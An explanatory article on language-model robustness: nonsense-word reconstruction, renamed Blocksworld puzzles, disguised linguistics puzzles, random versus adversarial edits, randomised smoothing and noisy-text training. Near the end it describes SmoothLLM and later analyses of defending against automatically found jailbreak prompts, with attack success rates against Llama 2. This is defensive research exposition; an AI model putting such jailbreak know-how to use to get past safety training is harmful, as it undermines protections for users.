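Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" is full of invented words, but its grammar and small words are ordinary English, so readers can tell that "the slithy toves" are things of some kind. Researchers make similar text by replacing content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and keeping function words such as "the", "if" and "some".

*Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (2020) describes how sentences with made-up words can test a model's logic. "All pigs sleep, but some pigs don't sleep" contradicts itself, and so does "All blickets wug, but some blickets don't wug". A model that detects both contradictions has learned what "all", "some" and "don't" contribute to any sentence. If it detects only the one about pigs, its grasp of those words depends on having familiar words around them.

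A harder task is to recover the original text. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most content words in ordinary passages with pronounceable nonsense. They kept the word order, the function words and endings such as "-ing" and "-ed", and used the same nonsense word each time a given word appeared. In a passage about American law, "federal law" became "sprarb phlaint" and "state law" became "strith phlaint". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the topic as federal law overriding state law, but it reconstructed an example about labels on hearing aids as one about warnings on cigarettes.

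In this test, a correct answer is evidence of very good guessing from context, because the nonsense words carry no information. The model arrived at cigarettes by the same guessing, filling the gap with something likely because nothing in the disguised passage identifies the product.

The law passage comes from a published paper, so Gemini might have seen it in training. To avoid this problem, the researchers also tried texts that were only hours or days old. One was a sports report from that day, in which a player "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". Gemini correctly translated this as 88 receptions for 884 yards, since those numbers fit American football, but it got both teams wrong and turned "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth". In a Reddit post, someone asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 correctly inferred that the writer was worried about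 a food from the grocery store, but guessed that it was MSG. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", o3 recovered almost the whole post, though it wrote beef instead of pork.

In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) turned 150 passages from podcasts, screenplays and fiction into Jabberwocky-style nonsense and had GPT-5.1 translate them back. A separate model scored how similar each translation was to the original. The average score was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between a translation and a random other passage of the same genre. Performance depended heavily on model size and training. Models without instruction training couldn't do the task, and only reasoning models did it well.

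A translation can score above average even when it gets the scene wrong. One original sentence describes an old mare grazing in a sunny pasture. GPT-5.1 first translated it as a woman pacing in a small room, which scored 0.37. Given more of the disguised passage, it produced a young person playing near a path. That scored 0.64, which is above average, though it mentions neither the horse nor the pasture.

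The researchers also changed what the disguise left behind:

| Version of the disguised text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Nonsense words | 0.59 |
| Every content word replaced with "BLANK" | 0.59 |
| Punctuation mostly removed | 0.56 |
| Auxiliary verbs also replaced | 0.56 |
| Auxiliary verbs and prepositions also replaced | 0.50 |
| Lowercase, numbers removed | 0.48 |

Using "BLANK" throughout hides which words repeat. This made no difference on average, though the results varied more from passage to passage. Capitals, numbers and small words evidently supply most of the clues.

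Memorization explains the best result but not the others. The one nearly perfect translation (0.99) was of Dickens's *Great Expectations*, which was certainly in the model's training data. In nine matched pairs, texts from the training data scored 0.69 and unpublished student essays scored 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most people can't read such passages, but they can learn something from them. In an earlier experiment that Lupyan and Yang describe, people read a 600-word children's story written in nonsense words once. Afterwards, 38 percent picked "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which stood for "cricket", compared with none of those who hadn't read the story.

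### A blocks puzzle under two sets of names

Planning puzzles allow a cleaner test, because the question contains all the rules and a program can check the answer. In Blocksworld, a classic puzzle from AI research, a hand moves blocks one at a time until they match a target arrangement. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes versions of Blocksworld that replace the names with misleading words or random strings. A conventional planning program solves these versions the same way as the original, because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

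The small puzzle below uses the vocabulary of Mystery Blocksworld, the version with misleading words. The table leaves out two actions that the puzzle doesn't need. It also leaves out the facts that each action makes false.

| | Plain | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A and B are on the table, both are clear (nothing on top), and the hand is empty | Planet A, planet B, province A, province B, harmony |
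| Goal | A is on B | A craves B |
| First action | Pick up a block. It must be clear and on the table, and the hand must be empty. The hand then holds it. | Attack an object. It needs province, planet and harmony. The result is pain for that object. |
| Second action | Stack a held block on another, which must be clear. The held block is then on the other. | Overcome one object from another. It needs pain for the one and province for the other. The one then craves the other. |
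| Solution | Pick up A, stack A on B | Attack A, overcome A from B |

The renamed puzzle can be solved by working backwards from its goal, which is for A to crave B. Only overcoming A from B achieves this, and that action requires pain A and province B. Province B is true from the start. Attacking A produces pain A, and everything the attack requires is also true from the start. The solution is to attack A and then overcome A from B, the same two steps as before the renaming.

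A reader of the plain version of Blocksworld can picture a hand and two blocks without working through the rules. If a model solves the plain version but fails the renamed one, it probably relied on the usual meanings of "pick up" and "stack". If it solves both, it can apply rules it has only just read, unless it recognised Blocksworld despite the new names.

### From near zero to near parity

Early models relied heavily on the names. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the GPT-3 models found the shortest plan for at most 8 of 600 renamed problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested ten newer models on 600 problems with three to five blocks in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). The best solved 62.6 percent of the plain problems, but none reached 5 percent on the renamed ones. Telling GPT-4 what each new name stood for raised its score only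 to 10 percent.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did much better. It solved 97.8 percent of the plain problems, 52.8 percent of those with misleading words and 37.3 percent of those with random strings. Since then the gap has kept shrinking. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new and much harder problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks, and replaced all the names with random strings. The table shows how many problems each model solved.

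| Model | Plain names | Random strings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234 problems in each version. Models have almost no room left to improve on the older, easier PlanBench problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a small and cheap model, averaged about 97 percent across four problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld.

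Recognition could explain some of this success, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently identified four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure, including Blocksworld, and never identified the other four. If its score depended mainly on recognition, it should have lost more on the puzzles it didn't recognise. It lost seven problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the recognised kinds and from 141 to 134 on the others.

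A model's accuracy on a renamed task depends heavily on the new names. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the open reasoning model QwQ-32B 300 Blocksworld problems under fifteen sets of names. It solved 96 percent with the plain names and between 5 and 47 percent with the others. Accuracy fell most with names that suggested a different but coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting or a court case, and less with names that had no connection to one another. With random strings, the model recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and needed about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000.

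Kharlapenko and colleagues also looked at QwQ's hidden states as it reasoned. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, its states for a renamed action became more like those for the same action under other names. When the researchers inserted late states from successful attempts early in new ones, accuracy rose from 33 percent to as much as 43 percent. The model seems to learn what "attack" means in the puzzle by working with it, and this helps it find the answer.

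### Language puzzles in a disguised spelling

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate something new. A model that already knows the language doesn't need to work out the rules.

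To remove that advantage, the researchers consistently replaced letters of the puzzle language with other letters while preserving the rules that the solver is meant to discover. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is "-siz" after e or i, "-suz" after o or u, "-süz" after ö or ü, and "-sız" after a or ı. A disguise can exchange one of these pairs of vowels for another, but splitting a pair destroys the pattern that the solver needs. For each of 82 problems, specialists wrote rules for which letters could be exchanged, and a program then generated up to six disguised versions of each problem.

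A correct answer to a disguised puzzle is good evidence that the model worked out the language from the examples. The best models in the study got about 59 percent right with the original spelling and 48 percent with disguised spelling. GPT-5's score fell to 29 percent when the researchers counted only the version of each question it did worst on, so it often solved a puzzle in one disguise and failed it in another. Scores fell most for well-known languages, including a drop of 59 points on a Japanese problem.

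### Lost meaning or harder reading?

Renaming removes meaning, but it also makes a text harder to read. Random strings break into odd tokens, and the solver has to keep track of arbitrary labels. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (2023) suggests that this difficulty affects reasoning. In its experiments, ChatGPT reasoned worse when the relations in a logic problem had names like "yufevh" than when they had names like "r1". Both kinds of name are meaningless, but the model sometimes mistook the garbled ones for typos.

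Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones. The open model Qwen 2.5-72B solved 67.5 percent of the problems with no names replaced, 47.5 percent with half replaced and 40 percent with all replaced. The shortest plans stayed the same throughout, and the model never refused to answer, so Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to lost meaning. But unchanged plans only show that the problems didn't get harder to solve. The model's extra failures were malformed actions and actions that the rules didn't allow, and trouble reading and copying strange names would lead to those mistakes too. The drop is also only 11 problems.

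Comparing different kinds of new name is a better control. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested models on working out the state of a game several moves ahead from its formal rules. Renaming lowered their scores only mildly, with dictionary words doing the most harm and random strings the least. If unfamiliar tokens caused the harm, dictionary words should have done the least, because they split into ordinary tokens. QwQ's trouble with planting and harvesting is similar evidence. In both cases the models were evidently using what the names normally mean, though misleading a model isn't quite the same as leaving it without hints.

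Khouja and colleagues tested reading load directly on people by randomly assigning 172 volunteers to an original or a disguised version of one of six fairly easy problems. Those given a disguised version scored 5.7 points lower. On the same six problems, the average model lost 8.6 points and the reasoning models lost 5.8. So on easy puzzles, the extra effort of reading a strange spelling could account for most of the average model's loss and nearly all of the reasoning models' loss. The study has no such comparison for the hard problems, but two former medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample of the disguised puzzles and found that the same steps still solved them.

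Their check on tokens is weaker. They tested whether Aya-23-35B, an open multilingual model, would do better on disguised text with every letter as a separate token. It didn't, which they take as evidence against tokens as the cause. But separating the letters of the original text lowered the model's score from 8.7 to 5.3 percent, almost as much as the disguise did (to 5.0 percent). The unusual tokens may have lowered the score, or the model may no longer have recognised a language it had learned. The scores are too low to distinguish these explanations.

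The larger losses in well-known languages don't show whether prior knowledge or tokenization is the cause either. Models know those languages better, but their tokenizers also suit those languages better, so a new spelling breaks up more familiar tokens.

Two other controls deal with memory and knowledge. Khouja and colleagues obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online, and the models' scores fell about as much on those as on the others, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. They also removed the information needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o still got 8 percent of the answers right with the original spelling and 2 percent with the disguised spelling. In one case it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh.

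## Random noise, adversarial edits and what a good score guarantees

Nearly all the noise in the tests so far is random, and the scores are averages over many random changes. They measure average-case robustness, which is how well a model copes with typical damaged text. A model with a high average may still fail on one small change that the program never drew. Worst-case robustness is performance on the most damaging change that the test allows. To estimate it, researchers search for adversarial edits, which are changes chosen because they make the model fail.

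Nguyen and Chen set out the usual conditions. Suppose a model $f$ gives the right answer $y$ to an input $x$. An edited input $x^*$ counts as adversarial if

$$f(x^*) \neq y, \qquad y \text{ is still the right answer to } x^*, \qquad d(x, x^*) \le D$$

where $d$ is the number of words that differ and $D$ is the limit on changed words. A random test draws a text that meets the last condition and records whether the model fails. A search goes through the same set of allowed texts until it finds a failure. Both rely on the middle condition, which a program can't easily check.

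### Searches on text classifiers

This research began with classifiers, models that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. *HotFlip* (2017) attacked a classifier that read text one character at a time. A 200-letter review has 5,000 possible single-letter substitutions, and running the model on each would be slow. HotFlip instead used the model's gradient, which estimates how much each change to the input would increase the model's error. Estimating the best single change this way takes one run of the model and one gradient calculation, according to *White-to-Black* (2019). HotFlip then added further changes to the most promising ones, step by step.

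Calculating a gradient requires access to the model's internals. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that needs only the model's outputs. It ranks the words of a text by their importance to the classifier's decision and replaces them with synonyms until the decision changes. It succeeded against BERT on more than 80 percent of texts.

One adversarial search found that a BERT classifier rated "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but as positive when "film" became "films". Random noise would rarely produce that change.

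### Edits that changed the right answer

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined edits made by TextFooler and an earlier program, GeneticAttack, and found that many of the reported successes were invalid. In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, as a human reader might.

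Morris and colleagues write that an adversarial edit may have to preserve the meaning, keep the grammar correct, stay close to the original spelling, or look as if nobody had changed the text, depending on its purpose. They asked people to rate whether edits preserved meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues set. A grammar checker found that 38 percent of the edits introduced errors.

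When TextFooler had to use closer synonyms and keep its sentences grammatical, its success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20. TextFooler had reported more successes than GeneticAttack, but GeneticAttack's search found more successful attacks when both had to follow the same stricter rules.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a later study with 378 participants, tested nine attacks on sentiment classification. Participants gave the intended label to 88.8 percent of the original texts and 71.9 percent of the edited ones. For two of the attacks, they did little better than guessing.

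Edits that change the right answer distort adversarial searches more than random tests. Suppose a program can make 10,000 synonym swaps in a set of reviews. Of these, 100 change the right answer, and another 50 make the model answer wrongly without changing the right answer. A model that reads the 100 altered reviews correctly will change its answer on all of them, so a search that counts every changed answer as a success reports 150 successes, two thirds of them invalid. In a random test, the same 100 swaps would lower the score by only one percentage point. The invalid share also grows as models improve, because a better model makes fewer real mistakes but still responds to changes in meaning.

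### How a half-point loss can hide a likely failure

A simple calculation connects random noise with searching. Suppose a share $p$ of the allowed edits to a question makes the model fail. One random edit then causes a failure with probability $p$, and random noise lowers average accuracy by the same amount. Someone who wants a failure can keep trying. Each try misses with probability $1-p$, so if the tries are independent, all $n$ of them miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability of finding at least one failure is

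$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 0.5 percent, random noise lowers the model's accuracy by half a percentage point, which is too small a drop to notice on most tests. The table shows how the chance of finding a failure grows with the number of tries.

| Random tries | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 500 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The formula assumes that every try is a fresh random draw. A guided search breaks this assumption because it chooses each try based on the results of earlier ones, and it will usually need fewer tries. A poor search that keeps trying slight variations of a failed edit may need more.

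The 92 percent calculation also uses the same $p$ for every question. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied the same formula in the opposite setting, where a model gets several attempts at a mathematics problem and needs only one to be right. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all 128 problems, that chance fell much more slowly, because a few problems had a tiny chance of success on any one attempt.

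In each row of the next table, random noise lowers the model's score by half a point on average.

| How the failures are spread | Questions where 500 random tries find a failure |
|---|---|
| Every question fails on 0.5% of edits | 92% |
| One question in 10 fails on 5% of edits, the others never | 10% |
| One question in 200 fails on every edit, the others never | 0.5% |

The loss under random noise therefore can't show how a model would do against repeated tries. For a given average loss, the worst case is an even spread across questions, as in the first row. To tell the rows apart, a researcher has to apply many random edits to each question and count the questions that the model gets right every time. Khouja and colleagues did something similar with their language puzzles, and GPT-5's score fell sharply when they counted only the version of each question it did worst on.

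A failure can also turn up without anyone searching for it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. If each query $i$ has its own probability $p_i$ of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure among $n$ queries is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

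If the failure probability $p_i$ is 0.5 percent for every query, a test of 100 queries has a 61 percent chance of showing no failures, but at least one of 10,000 users who each make their own typos will almost certainly see a failure. Even 1,000 random edits without a failure show only that $p$ is below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

### Random and chosen typos on the same models

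Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, searched for harmful typos using only ordinary typing errors: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space. Their program used the model's gradients to find influential words, tried typos in them, kept the most harmful one and repeated the process. Mistral 7B, a small open model, solved 43.7 percent of the clean GSM8K problems, 38.6 percent after one chosen typo, 27.1 percent after four and 19.2 percent after eight.

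Gan and colleagues also made four random typos in each question. The table gives average accuracy over GSM8K and two broader sets of questions, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU.

| Model | Clean | Four random typos | Four chosen typos | Loss, random | Loss, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.1 | 47.5 | 38.2 | 2.6 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 45.3 | 45.0 | 37.0 | 0.3 | 8.3 |
| Vicuna 33B | 49.8 | 49.2 | 40.1 | 0.6 | 9.7 |

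Chosen typos caused about 5 times as much loss as random ones for Mistral and nearly 30 times as much for Gemma, so the loss from random typos doesn't predict the size of the loss from chosen ones. The three models rank in the same order on both losses, but the random losses for Gemma and Vicuna are too small to rank them reliably. The paper reports a loss of 6.3 for Gemma with chosen typos, but its own averages give 8.3.

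The chosen typos weren't necessarily the worst possible, because the program looked for typos that made the model more likely to reply that it couldn't answer, which is only an indirect way of finding wrong answers. For Vicuna and the larger models, the researchers reused typos they had chosen to harm Mistral. They tested GPT-4 on 100 questions from each set, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 88 to 81 percent after eight of these typos. Nobody searched for typos that would harm GPT-4, so this result shows only that typos chosen to harm Mistral did little harm to GPT-4. It doesn't establish Gan and colleagues' conclusion that typos barely matter to a model with human-like understanding.

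*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) makes a closer comparison. The researchers replaced tokens at random positions in a text, either with random tokens or with harmful ones found by a gradient search. Both versions changed the same positions, so only the choice of replacement differed. They measured the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each next token, so a higher loss means worse prediction. The table shows the loss at target replacement rates of 5 and 30 percent.

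| Model | Random, 5% | Chosen, 5% | Random, 30% | Chosen, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.54 | 5.07 | 8.41 | 9.87 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.38 | 5.03 | 8.35 | 10.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.22 | 4.81 | 8.87 | 10.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

Chosen replacements did more harm than random ones in every comparison. At 5 percent noise, the six models ranked in the same order under both kinds, but that may only reflect how well each model predicts clean text. At 30 percent, the rankings differed. Among the GPT-2 models, which are easier to compare because they share a tokenizer, XL had the lowest loss with random tokens, but Medium had the lowest with chosen ones.

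The loss probably also includes the replaced tokens themselves, which a model can fail to predict without misreading the text. A second measure avoids this by comparing what the model writes next with what it writes after the clean text. When the target was to replace 5 percent of the tokens, GPT-2's continuation differed by 18 percent after random replacements and 25 percent after chosen ones, measured as edit distance divided by length. All six models are small and old, and the study didn't test their accuracy on any task.

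A model's scores on random noise and adversarial edits can differ partly because an adversarial edit exploits a particular model. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that different models respond to random word-level noise in much the same way, but that their responses to character-level noise depend on how each tokenizer splits the damaged words. Models that respond similarly to random word noise may still have different weak points that an adversarial search could find.

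*Brittlebench* is a small step toward a worst-case score. Romanou and colleagues group similar changes and report the loss from the most harmful kind in each group. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.5 points to the worst kind of word-level change, compared with 4.3 to typos. But they average the loss from each kind of change over questions, so the score doesn't measure how a model would do if someone picked the worst change for each question.

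### Defences that add random noise

Random noise can also protect a model against chosen edits. The main method, randomised smoothing, came from work on images. *Text-CRS* (2023) describes it in three steps. Researchers take a classifier, build a smoothed version that returns the most likely answer when the input has random noise in it, and calculate how large a change to the input could be without altering that answer. In practice, they run the classifier on many noisy copies and let the results vote. For bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit is

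$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the winning answer and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$ and a vote of 90 percent to 10, $R$ is 1.28. No change smaller than that can alter the answer, even if an attacker chooses it with full knowledge of the model. An average score on random noise gives no such guarantee.

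Nobody can add a little bell-curve noise to a word, so versions for text change or hide words instead. In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023), the program hides a random share of the words in each copy. If an attacker changes some words and a copy hides all of them, the model sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. Only copies that leave a changed word visible can vote differently. For a text of $L$ words with $h$ hidden and $a$ changed, the share of such copies is

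$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{L-a}{L-h}}{\binom{L}{L-h}}$$

Take a ten-word text and copies that each show only two words. If the attacker changes one word, $\Delta$ is 1 − 36/45, or 20 percent. If the right answer got 75 percent of the votes on the clean text, it still gets at least 55 percent, a majority. If the attacker changes two words, $\Delta$ rises to 38 percent and the guarantee no longer holds. (The full formula multiplies $\Delta$ by a factor that can make the guarantee somewhat stronger.)

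This protection leaves the model with very little of the text to read. In the simple version of the formula, the copies have to hide more than half the words to protect against even one change. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) note in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that a smoothed model can only be as good as the original model is on noisy input. They add that smoothing takes many runs per question and mostly suits classification, where answers are easy to count as votes.

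Zhou and colleagues propose a guarantee that takes less computation but covers only random noise. It limits how much the noise can change a model's output, with a probability that the user sets in advance. If that probability is 99.5 percent, the remaining half a percent of noisy inputs, which is the $p$ of the earlier example, could all cause failures. The guarantee therefore offers little protection against someone who searches for those inputs.

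The worst-case guarantees for language models are still small. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) smoothed a version of GPT-4o used to detect unsafe text. On average, they could guarantee its answer against changes at about two positions. With Llama 3 8B, in an easier setting where an attacker can only add text at the end, the average was 6.4 positions. *CluCERT* (2025), a more recent attempt, also describes the use of smoothing for text as limited.

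*SmoothLLM* (2023) applied the idea to generated text, as a defence against prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The method changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each, and returns a response that agrees with the majority on whether to comply. It relies on the fact that attack text found by automatic search tends to stop working when a few of its characters change.

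The guarantee needs a stricter assumption, that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of the attacker's text have changed. The chance that one copy is harmless is then at least the chance that $k$ or more of the random changes land in that text. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two older 7-billion-parameter models and found that it didn't hold, because the attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. For one attack on Llama 2, their fitted curve gives a success rate of 4.4 percent at six changed characters and levels off at 1.3 percent.

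They therefore replace "always fails" with "succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$". In their example, the attacker wrote 100 of the prompt's 240 characters, and SmoothLLM changes 24 of the 240. At least six changes land in the attacker's text 97.8 percent of the time. With $\varepsilon$ at 5 percent, each copy is harmless with probability at least 0.978 × 0.95, or about 93 percent. A majority vote over ten independent copies would then almost always be safe.

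This calculation has the same weakness as the 92 percent figure. The 5 percent is an average over many attack texts, and some may survive random changes much better than others. If one attack text in twenty survives nearly every random change, all ten copies will fail on it, and the defence will stop only 95 percent of attacks however many copies it uses. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker can't adapt to the defence, and they warn that their fitted curves may not apply to other models or attacks. Accidental noise can weaken safety behaviour too. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) found this with typos and paraphrases, though these changes sometimes turned an unsafe answer into a refusal.

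### Changes that a model should notice

A smoothed model keeps its answer after any small enough edit, even one that should change the answer. A guarantee that covers any one-word edit also covers replacing "max" with "min", so a model with a larger guarantee can be worse at reading.

Nguyen and Chen handle this by scoring robustness and fidelity separately for programs that clean up noisy text before a model reads it. They give the program ten noisy copies of a sentence along with the original, and compare the eleven outputs:

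$$\text{robustness} = \frac{11 + 1 - \text{number of different outputs}}{11}$$

Fidelity is the average share of words in the outputs that match the clean sentence, so a program that always gives the same output scores 1 on robustness but close to 0 on fidelity.

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for both kinds of insensitivity. They edited the descriptions of 50 LeetCode programming problems, either deleting increasing amounts of the text or reversing an important word, for example from "max" to "min". They then ran the models' programs on the tests for the original problems. A program that still passes after a reversal has usually solved the old problem and ignored the change.

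With 90 percent of the description deleted, 85 percent of the programs still passed. The models had also solved only about 85 to 92 percent of the unchanged problems, so the deletions cost them almost nothing. No reader could work out a problem from so little text. The function name was still there, though, and when the researchers replaced it with a neutral word, the pass rate fell to 65 percent. The models had probably met these problems in training and recognised them from the remaining clues. (The 90 percent is uncertain, because the paper also says that each of ten steps removed a tenth of the remaining text, which would leave 35 percent of it.)

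After a reversal, 46 percent of the programs still passed the old tests. Ismailov and Asanova conclude that only 54 percent of the answers responded to the change. Even that figure is too high, because it includes programs for problems the model couldn't solve before the reversal, which also fail the old tests. Nobody tested whether the rest of the 54 percent solved the new problem.

The noisy-channel rule can explain these results. The title, the function name and the model's memory of the problem all make "max" more likely, and a model that gives them too much weight will treat "min" as a slip. When the researchers hid the function name, which weakened the evidence from context, the models followed the written word more often, and the share of programs that still passed the old tests after a reversal fell from 46 to 34 percent. The models that reason before answering were no better at noticing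 reversals.

Ismailov and Asanova also replaced common words with obscure technical ones, and the models' responses to these edits are harder to judge. In a problem about counting groups of "non-space characters", they changed "characters" to "phonemes", the sounds of speech. All six models still split the text at its spaces. That may be the most sensible reading, because written text contains no phonemes, but asking what the user meant would be safer.

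*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models of different strength with gradually increasing changes to their input. The stronger models coped well with surface changes that kept the meaning, but all four did badly on conflicting instructions and on questions with an impossible premise, where a reliable model should refuse or point out the problem. This suggests that better models don't automatically improve on both kinds of input.

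## Ways to make models rely less on context

A model relies less on context if it reads the letters better or gives the surrounding text less weight. Researchers have tried to achieve one or the other by changing the training text, the units a model reads, how it learns to see a page, the prompt, or the rule for choosing each output token.

### Training on damaged text

The oldest remedy is to add errors to the training text. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained translation models on French, German and Czech sentences with errors, paired with clean English translations, and then tested each model on every kind of error. The table shows BLEU scores for a French-to-English model that builds its representation of a word from the word's characters. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

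| Training text | Clean | Two letters swapped | All letters scrambled | Keyboard typos | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Two letters swapped | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| All letters scrambled | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human misspellings | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
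| Scrambles, typos and misspellings mixed | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of noise generally protected the model against only that kind. Training on full scrambles also protected it against swaps, which are a mild form of scrambling, but training on swaps did not help with full scrambles. Only training on the mixture gave good scores throughout, and it lowered the score on clean text by 5.5 points.

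Each kind of noise seems to teach the model a different rule. Belinkov and Bisk found that training on scrambled words made the weights more nearly equal within each filter that the model runs over a word's characters. A filter with equal weights ignores the order of the letters, which helps with scrambled words but not with wrong letters.

They also built a model that ignores the order of letters in a word, because it represents each word as the average of its characters. It scored 34.3 on French whether or not the words were scrambled, and 4.3 on keyboard typos. Such a model can distinguish "form" from "from" only by context. So training on scrambled text can raise a model's score on noisy text while making it depend more on context.

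Artificial noise also left out the errors that people make most. In a sample of about 40 German misspellings, 34 percent spelled the word as it sounds ("Trozdem" for "Trotzdem") and 32 percent were missing letters, and none of the artificial noise programs targeted either kind. The score of 36.0 for training on human misspellings is probably too high, because Belinkov and Bisk drew the training and test errors from the same lists, so the model had already seen many of the test misspellings.

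*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) used the same translation benchmark, training models on text with only artificial noise and testing them on text with human misspellings. It reports a significant gain on texts with many misspellings. In Belinkov and Bisk's earlier results, by contrast, the French models trained on artificial noise scored 16 to 19 on human misspellings, about the same as the model trained on clean text. The choice of artificial errors probably matters a great deal.

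More recently, further training on scrambled Wikipedia articles let Llama 2 13B beat a much larger model at unscrambling. But translation and unscrambling models learn to turn damaged text into clean text, and a model that does this while transcribing changes the text it should copy. To copy faithfully, a model has to train on examples where the damaged string is the right answer. Liu and colleagues included such examples in the training data for their document reader, MonkeyOCRv2. They rendered random combinations of characters as images, mainly to cover rare characters, and trained the model to transcribe them exactly.

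Cleaning the text first avoids retraining the model. Belinkov and Bisk ran misspelled text through Google's spell checker, accepted its first suggestions, and passed the result to Google Translate. The translation score rose from 16.7 to 21.4 for French and from 18.6 to 25.0 for German, still far below the 43.3 and 38.7 for clean text. For Czech, where the checker often offered many possible word endings, the score fell from 12.3 to 11.2.

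### Reading bytes instead of word pieces

A typo breaks a familiar token into unfamiliar ones, so some researchers have built models that read bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three. Processing every byte separately takes a lot of computation, because a text has several times as many bytes as tokens.

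*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) solves this by grouping bytes into patches. A new patch begins where a small language model is uncertain about the next byte, often at the start of a word. A small network turns the bytes of each patch into a vector, the large main network processes the vectors, and another small network turns the results back into bytes.

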